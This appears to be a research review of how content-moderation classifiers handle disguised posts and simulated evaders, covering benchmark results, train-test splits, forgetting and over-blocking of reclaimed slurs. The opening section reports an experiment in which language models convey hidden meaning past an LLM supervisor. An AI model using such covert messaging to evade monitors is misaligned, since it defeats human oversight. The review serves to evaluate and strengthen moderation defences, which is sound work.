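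The researchers ran 15 trials of 50 conversations for each condition, with GPT-4o-mini as the supervisor. Each conversation could last up to five turns, so a trial had at most 250 turns. GPT-4o, the best participant, completed 136.2 turns in the pet sale and 84.2 in a game about passing on a four-digit password. Qwen-turbo completed only about 50 in each. These totals appear to be averages per trial. If so, Qwen-turbo lasted about one turn per conversation on average before the supervisor stopped it. The participants improved, but the supervisor still stopped many of their conversations.

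Participants conveyed information more accurately in the pet sale than in the password game. Cai and colleagues suggest that pets are easier to describe indirectly. Guessing may also have helped, since the examples given for the pet, the currency, the time and the meeting place each list three options. A participant that knew the options could guess a third of these details correctly, compared with a tenth of the digits in a password.

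Forty people rated a sample of the conversations, and their average scores were at least 3.4 out of 5 on most questions. The sample included only successful conversations by GPT-4o, and the raters knew that the speakers were trying to avoid moderation. They rated how clear the hidden meaning was, but didn't have to say what it was. Some found the language in the pet sale forced. One speaker called a parrot a "tropical chatterbird", a phrase a buyer is unlikely to use in a private message.

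Cai and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Their models relied on analogy and hints and rarely invented code words, perhaps because developers train commercial models to write in a conventional style. Each conversation had only two participants, whereas a code word on a real platform spreads through a community, changes and sometimes dies out. The researchers ran no formal statistical tests and say the models' strategies may not reflect how people behave.

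### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Simulations allow comparisons that are impossible on a real platform. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025) simulate toxic conversations with and without moderation, keeping everything else the same. They found that moderation tailored to the individual worked best. This result may not hold on a real platform if the simulated users respond to moderation differently from people.

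Researchers often don't check whether a model behaves like the people it stands in for. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 studies and found that seven had no human data for comparison. Social media simulations that do have such data often compare generated posts with real posts from sites such as Twitter or Reddit, according to *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025). This can show whether the posts look realistic, but not whether a simulated evader revises its text as people do, because published posts don't include users' earlier attempts. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which recreates a technology forum from the site Voat, adds that researchers can rarely get data on how the individuals they simulate behaved.

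The best direct comparisons of real and simulated users come from conversations with AI assistants, and their results differ. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service assistants succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite, gave information without being asked and tolerated the assistant's mistakes. *SimulatorArena* (2025), however, concludes that simulated users given varied profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for people. Neither study tested evasion, but the simulated customers' wordiness resembles the elaborate descriptions in the pet sale.

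A simulator that works in one setting may fail in another. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) tried to imitate users of X in English and German. They recommend checking a simulator's realism in the same setting in which it was fitted. By that standard, a simulator fitted to Chinese advertisements would need a separate check before being used to test a filter for English insults.

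### The data that would settle it

To validate a simulated evader, researchers need real sequences of attempts, with the moderation outcome of each one. Let *x* be the text a user submits on a given try and *y* what the platform then shows the user. A simulator has to estimate the probability of the next step from everything that came before:

$$P(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,y_1,\ldots,x_t,y_t)$$

A person whose post is blocked may give up rather than try again. Researchers could fit the language model to some users' attempts and test it on others, comparing how much simulated and real users change their posts between attempts, which kinds of disguise they choose, how often they succeed on each try and when they quit. They would also need to know whether the intended readers understood the versions that got through.

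If a simulator gives up sooner or later than people do, the worse classifier can look better. Suppose classifier A lets through 30% of posts at the first simple disguise and never lets through the rest. Classifier B lets through 10% of attempts, regardless of the post or the number of earlier attempts. If people give up after one try, A lets through 30% of posts and B only 10%. With a simulator that always makes twelve tries, the figures would be 30% for A and 72% for B, so the platform would choose A even though its users get more posts past A than they would past B.

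The Roblox recordings come from real users who revised masked messages, but they lack the wording that the filter blocked. A small number of users accounted for most of the masked messages. A simulator should reproduce that pattern, which it would not do if all its simulated users were equally persistent.

The spam experiment by Ke and colleagues did record the blocked versions. Researchers could give a language model the same task, then check whether it scored about as well as the human participants and whether random errors in the filter hindered it as much as they hindered them. This would be only a modest first test, given the limits of experiments with paid attackers.

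Platforms are in the best position to do better because they receive every blocked message along with its time, account and outcome. They could hardly publish these messages, since many are private or come from children, but they could run the comparison internally and release only summary figures, such as the share of users who try again after a block and the share of those who get through.

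## Does training on known disguises protect against new ones, and at what cost?

A platform can use the disguised posts it collects to improve its classifier. Engineers can correct odd spellings before classification, switch to a model that processes text one character at a time, train the model on disguised examples, or retrain it whenever a new disguise appears. These methods all work best on known disguises, and any of them can make the classifier block more permitted posts.

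### Restoring the usual spelling

Before a post is classified, a program can replace look-alike letters from other alphabets with Latin ones, close gaps inside words, shorten runs of repeated letters and turn digits back into letters. This can easily defeat most uses of a disguise, as removing accents did in the tests of ANTHRO.

In *Baszta* (2026), the developers of a Polish safety classifier tested such a program on 520 prompts. They disguised the prompts in six ways and ran them through the classifier with and without the restoring step. They measured F1 and the flip rate, the share of prompts that received a different label from their undisguised versions. A low flip rate means the disguise had little effect, but the labels may still be wrong, because a threat that the classifier misses in both its plain and disguised forms doesn't count as a flip.

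The program also has to leave some text alone. Baszta's version doesn't change web addresses, email addresses or numbers, which a rule for turning digits into letters would ruin. A word such as "duck" is harder to handle. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2019), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, point out that some people write it in place of a swear word, while others mean the bird. Only the context shows which they mean, and a fixed rule ignores it. Code words that are also ordinary words cause the same problem.

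Testers can check separately whether a model can read a disguise and whether it can judge the message. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) describes a Korean dataset with neutral and toxic versions of the same text, each in plain and disguised form. In one task, the model classifies disguised text, and in another it restores disguised neutral text to plain form. Testers can also use the neutral versions to check whether the model damages harmless writing or flags it just because it looks odd.

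### Reading characters and training on disguises

A model that reads single characters receives nearly the same input for "idi0t" as for "idiot", while a model that reads word fragments may receive quite different tokens. Byte-level models read the numbers that computers use to store characters, so they can accept any symbol. Character and byte models process longer sequences than word-fragment models, which takes more computation, and they still have to learn that the altered word means the same as the original.

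Kurita and colleagues tested several models against the same attack. They used public comments to compile a list of 50,000 words associated with toxicity, then disguised those words in other comments by scrambling letters, substituting look-alikes or choosing a similarly spelled word. They also added harmless text copied from the same comment. The attack, which required no access to the classifier, cut recall on Wikipedia comments by about 36% for ELMo, a language model that reads characters, and by about as much for BERT, which reads word fragments.

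The researchers also built a model that reads characters and trained it to guess the original word from the altered letters and the surrounding text. When they altered only the spelling, it did slightly better than BERT, with a recall of 0.64 against 0.61. When they only added harmless text, BERT did better, with 0.88 against 0.81.

Training on disguised comments helped more. It raised BERT's recall from 0.60 to 0.77 on the attacked Wikipedia comments and from 0.34 to 0.45 on attacked tweets. Before the attack, recall had been 0.91 on the comments and 0.72 on the tweets. Kurita and colleagues disguised the training and test comments with the same methods and word list. They acknowledge that engineers would need to know an attacker's list in advance, and that an attacker can easily change it.

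The training also made BERT flag more permitted posts when the text was undisguised. Its recall on this text hardly changed, but its F1 fell. The published figures imply that its precision dropped from about 0.55 to 0.51 on Wikipedia comments and from 0.74 to 0.64 on tweets.

Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, tested training against an attacker that adapts. Their program, ToxicTrap, replaces words in a toxic text with near-synonyms or alters their letters until the classifier accepts the text. It succeeded on 72% of the tweets it attacked. When the researchers trained the classifier on ToxicTrap's output and ran the attack again on the new version, the success rate fell to 11%. The rate was 6% against a classifier trained on five other attack programs but not on ToxicTrap.

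This result is encouraging, but the researchers suggest that ToxicTrap may share underlying patterns with the five other programs. A new attack program does not necessarily produce a new class of disguise, and ToxicTrap does not generate code words. The classifier that performed best against it also did worse on ordinary tweets, where its average recall across the categories fell from 0.71 to 0.64. The attack success rate does not include this loss because ToxicTrap attacks only tweets that the classifier labelled correctly before they were disguised.

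### Nine disguises and the detectors that had not seen them

*Toxicity Detection Towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (Kang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset that keeps each class of disguise separate. It contains public comments, half of them toxic, altered with nine disguises. Seven of these change words, for example by inserting symbols or using abbreviations. The other two leave the comment intact and add either random harmless words or an introduction in which the writer claims to be an expert before it. Because the harmless comments are disguised too, a classifier can't succeed just by treating every odd spelling as toxic.

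Nine existing detectors, including services from Google and OpenAI, lost between 10.41 and 44.54 percentage points of accuracy on the disguised comments. However, the researchers had kept only comments that fooled a detector after disguise, so these losses don't apply to disguised comments in general. Llama 3 lost the most, falling to 40% accuracy, below the 50% expected from random guessing on a balanced collection. According to a later paper by the same group, Llama 3 was one of the models used to select the comments, which probably explains much of that result. The other eight detectors lost about 10 to 28 points.

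The researchers then trained a separate BERT classifier on each disguise and tested each one on all nine. The classifier trained on repeated letters was 84% accurate on that disguise but averaged only 50% on the other eight. On five of those eight, its accuracy was 50.00%, which suggests that it gave every comment the same label.

Kang and colleagues conclude that such classifiers can't generalise to unseen disguises, but in their results protection did extend to some similar ones. A classifier trained on words with missing letters was 81% accurate on words with swapped letters and 80% accurate on words with inserted symbols. Training on the expert introduction gave 90% accuracy on comments with random words in front. However, training on any of the word-level disguises gave only 50% or 51% accuracy on the expert introduction, a very different disguise.

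### Why a random split overstates protection

Researchers usually set aside a random portion of their examples for testing. If a program has replaced letters with digits in a thousand insults, the training and test sets will both contain words altered by that rule, such as "idi0t". The test then shows whether the classifier has learned the rule, but an evader who sees that the rule no longer works will try something else.

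Let *q* be the share of disguised posts that use a class of disguise missing from the training data. If the classifier catches a share *r* of the known classes and *v* of the new ones, its overall detection rate is

$$(1-q)r+qv$$

A random split makes *q*, the share of disguises that are new, almost zero in the test set. Suppose a classifier catches 86% of known disguises and 55% of new ones. Its measured catch rate on the random split will be about 86%, but if 30% of the disguises on the platform are new, the real rate is about 77%.

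Testers can estimate *v* by removing every example of one class from the training data and testing only on that class. They should repeat this for each class, because one may be much easier than another. They also have to decide how broad a class is. The test will be fairly easy if they hold out missing letters but leave swapped letters in the training data, and harder if they hold out all respellings. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, each classifier had seen only one disguise, which is a stricter test than most platforms need. Training on eight disguises and testing on the ninth would be closer to a platform's situation.

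A split by date comes closer still. Engineers might, for example, train the classifier on posts through March and test it on posts from April on. The later posts contain whatever mix of old and new disguises people actually used, so nobody has to define the classes. Repeating the test each month would show how quickly protection wears off. Published tests of this kind on disguised posts are hard to find, probably because they require a long record from one platform. Records collected by outsiders also lack later posts that the platform has already removed. If a pretrained language model's training data runs past the cutoff, it may already include slang from the test period.

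### Learning new disguises and forgetting old ones

If engineers keep retraining a model on the latest disguise, it can lose what it learned about earlier ones. Let *a* with subscripts *i* and *j* be its accuracy on disguise *j* after it has trained on the first *i* disguises. A complete test would report three quantities for each disguise:

$$\text{protection before training}=a_{j-1,j}$$

$$\text{gain from training}=a_{j,j}-a_{j-1,j}$$

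$$\text{forgetting by the end}=a_{j,j}-a_{9,j}$$

Kang and colleagues trained a classifier on their nine disguises in the order shown below. The first column of figures shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on one disguise each, which can serve as an estimate of accuracy just after learning that disguise. The replay version keeps some examples of earlier disguises and trains the new model to represent them much as the old one did.

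| Disguise, in order of introduction | Trained on this disguise alone | Plain updating, after all nine | Updating with replay, after all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inserted symbols | 81% | 54% | 83% |
| 2. Repeated letters | 84% | 59% | 75% |
| 3. Swapped letters | 86% | 61% | 83% |
| 4. Missing letters | 85% | 67% | 84% |
| 5. Look-alike characters | 81% | 55% | 79% |
| 6. Letters masked by symbols | 84% | 57% | 80% |
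| 7. Abbreviations | 80% | 54% | 80% |
| 8. Expert introduction | 93% | 92% | 93% |
| 9. Random words in front | 91% | 92% | 92% |
| Average | 85% | 66% | 83% |

With plain updating, the model learned the last two disguises well but lost much of its ability to recognise the first seven. Training on the expert introduction probably raised accuracy on it by about 40 points, since classifiers trained on any one of the first seven did no better than chance on it. The gain on the ninth disguise was probably small, because training on the eighth already gave 90% accuracy on it. Replay prevented most of the forgetting, though accuracy on repeated letters still ended nine points below that of a classifier trained only on them.

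*ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also gives the classifier a language model's notes on what a disguised text might mean and which parts might be toxic, alongside the text itself. Averaged over four orders of introducing the disguises, accuracy after the ninth was 86.5%, compared with 78.3% for plain updating and 85.9% for a classifier trained on all the data at once. Removing the notes lowered accuracy to 82.0%, a larger drop than removing the stored examples, which lowered it to 84.7%.

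The amount of forgetting is less certain than the amount of improvement. The group reported 65.64% for plain updating in 2024 and 79.49% in 2026, for what appears to be the same order of disguises, although its figures for several other methods are identical in both papers. If the 2026 figure is used as the baseline, there is much less forgetting to prevent.

The *ContiGuard* accuracies also cover only disguises that the classifier has already trained on. They measure how well it detects disguises once engineers have labelled examples of them, but not how many posts get through before then.

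The *ContiGuard* evaluation included NoisyHate, a collection of toxic comments with misspellings written by people. Kang and colleagues report that their system beat the previous best result of 67.2% on NoisyHate without having trained on it. This is some evidence that the system's protection extends beyond the artificial disguises it trained on. But because NoisyHate contains only toxic comments, a system can also score higher by flagging more comments of every kind, harmless ones included. The system did better on NoisyHate when it had trained on only 20% to 60% of the artificial examples. The researchers attribute this to people using milder disguises than the artificial ones, so further training on extreme disguises may not help against ordinary evaders.

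### Fine-tuned models against an evader that adapts

EvoHarmBench, which uses a language model to simulate an evader who keeps rewriting blocked posts, gives a less favourable result. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 5,000 posts from a real moderation platform, half harmful and half harmless, and tested each model against the simulated evader before and after fine-tuning.

| Moderator | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning |
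|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

The one improvement came largely from pornography, where the success rate of evasion against Qwen3-4B fell from 98.6% to 79.0%. For advertisements that direct readers elsewhere, it rose from 83.5% to 86.9%. Fine-tuning seems to have helped this model with one kind of content without making it harder to evade in general.

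These figures don't contradict the ToxicTrap result. ToxicTrap could only swap words and alter letters, and the classifier had trained on the output of similar programs. The evader in EvoHarmBench could rewrite the whole post, and the 5,000 training posts were ordinary moderation data, not rewrites made to beat these models. A more direct test would be to train a moderator on successful rewrites and then let the evader try again. When Dinan and colleagues did this with human attackers, fewer messages passed in each round until the task changed to replies in a conversation. Training on successful attacks can make a familiar kind of evasion harder, but an evader who can change methods still has an advantage.

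### Permitted posts that look like violations

Training a classifier to catch more disguises can increase over-blocking, the removal of posts that the rules allow. For example, members of a targeted group may use a reclaimed slur among themselves, often with pride or affection. An altered spelling can signal this friendly use, but a classifier trained to treat every variant of the slur as hateful will flag it anyway.

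Commercial services already have trouble with such words. *Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 audit, tested five moderation services with five million queries based on four datasets. The services often relied on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They blocked too many reclaimed slurs, too many replies arguing against hate, and too much content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. They also missed hate expressed through coded messages, though OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

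Newer language models haven't solved the problem. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general models, four systems built for moderation and Google's Perspective on posts containing any of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had labelled each use as reclaimed or derogatory. No system's labels reliably matched theirs, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Whether a system was built for moderation made little difference. Chance and Chang argue that adding definitions to a model's instructions can't supply the judgement of context these posts require.

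*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) emphasises that even the people concerned differ in their attitudes towards reclaimed words, so a single correct label may not exist. It also cites surveys in which Black and trans users were more likely than others to have posts or accounts removed for discussing identity or justice. Surveys can't show how many of those removals were mistakes, but the results are consistent with the errors found in the audits.

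There is less direct evidence about dialect. People who write as they speak may use "dat" for "that", and a classifier trained mostly on misspelled insults could learn to treat unusual spelling as a sign of abuse. Including harmless text with the same kinds of misspelling, as Kang and colleagues did, reduces this risk. But random typing errors don't represent a dialect well, because a dialect has regular spellings and its own vocabulary. Testers would need posts that break no rules, written by people who use the dialect.

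Some sex educators interviewed about TikTok already disguised permitted words because they expected the platform to misclassify them. If a program changes "seggs" back to "sex", the classifier will treat the lesson as it would have treated the plain version, which may still be wrong. Twitch's AutoMod, for example, held 89.5% of the harmless sentences with sensitive words in the test described earlier. Restoring the spelling for such a filter would remove the educators' workaround without fixing the original error. A fair test of the defence therefore needs lessons that use "seggs" as well as prohibited posts that do.

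### Two hundred more catches and 995 more mistakes

A small increase in the false positive rate, the share of permitted posts that the classifier flags, can outweigh a large improvement in detecting disguises. Suppose 5,000 of 1,000,000 posts break the rules, and 500 of those 5,000 are disguised. A new classifier catches 80% of the disguised posts instead of 40%, but its false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the platform removes everything the classifier flags, it will remove 200 more disguised posts and 995 more permitted ones.

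| | Old classifier | New classifier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised violations caught, out of 500 | 200 | 400 | +200 |
| Permitted posts removed, out of 995,000 | 995 | 1,990 | +995 |

The new classifier removes about five more permitted posts for every additional disguised violation it catches. The two increases would be equal if the false positive rate rose by only about 0.02 percentage points.

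Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the posts. A platform might accept five mistaken removals to stop a credible threat, but not to stop one more disguised swear word. If it sent flagged posts to human reviewers instead, the reviewers would have about 1,200 more posts to read, and the people who wrote them would face some delay.

The additional mistakes may also fall disproportionately on a small group, which the overall false positive rate would hide. Suppose that rate rises by 0.1 percentage points, 2% of permitted posts come from a community that uses reclaimed words, and half of the additional mistakes affect that community. Its false positive rate then rises by 2.5 points, while everyone else's rises by about 0.05.

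Most of the test collections are too small to detect such a change. Among 1,000 permitted posts, the old classifier would wrongly flag one on average and the new one two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With separate samples, a tester would need about 23,500 permitted posts per classifier for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A platform can reduce the reviewing by running both classifiers on the same million posts, without acting on the new one's decisions, and having reviewers read only the posts on which the two disagree. If the new classifier flags everything the old one did, and both catch the same undisguised violations, the reviewers would have 1,195 posts to read.
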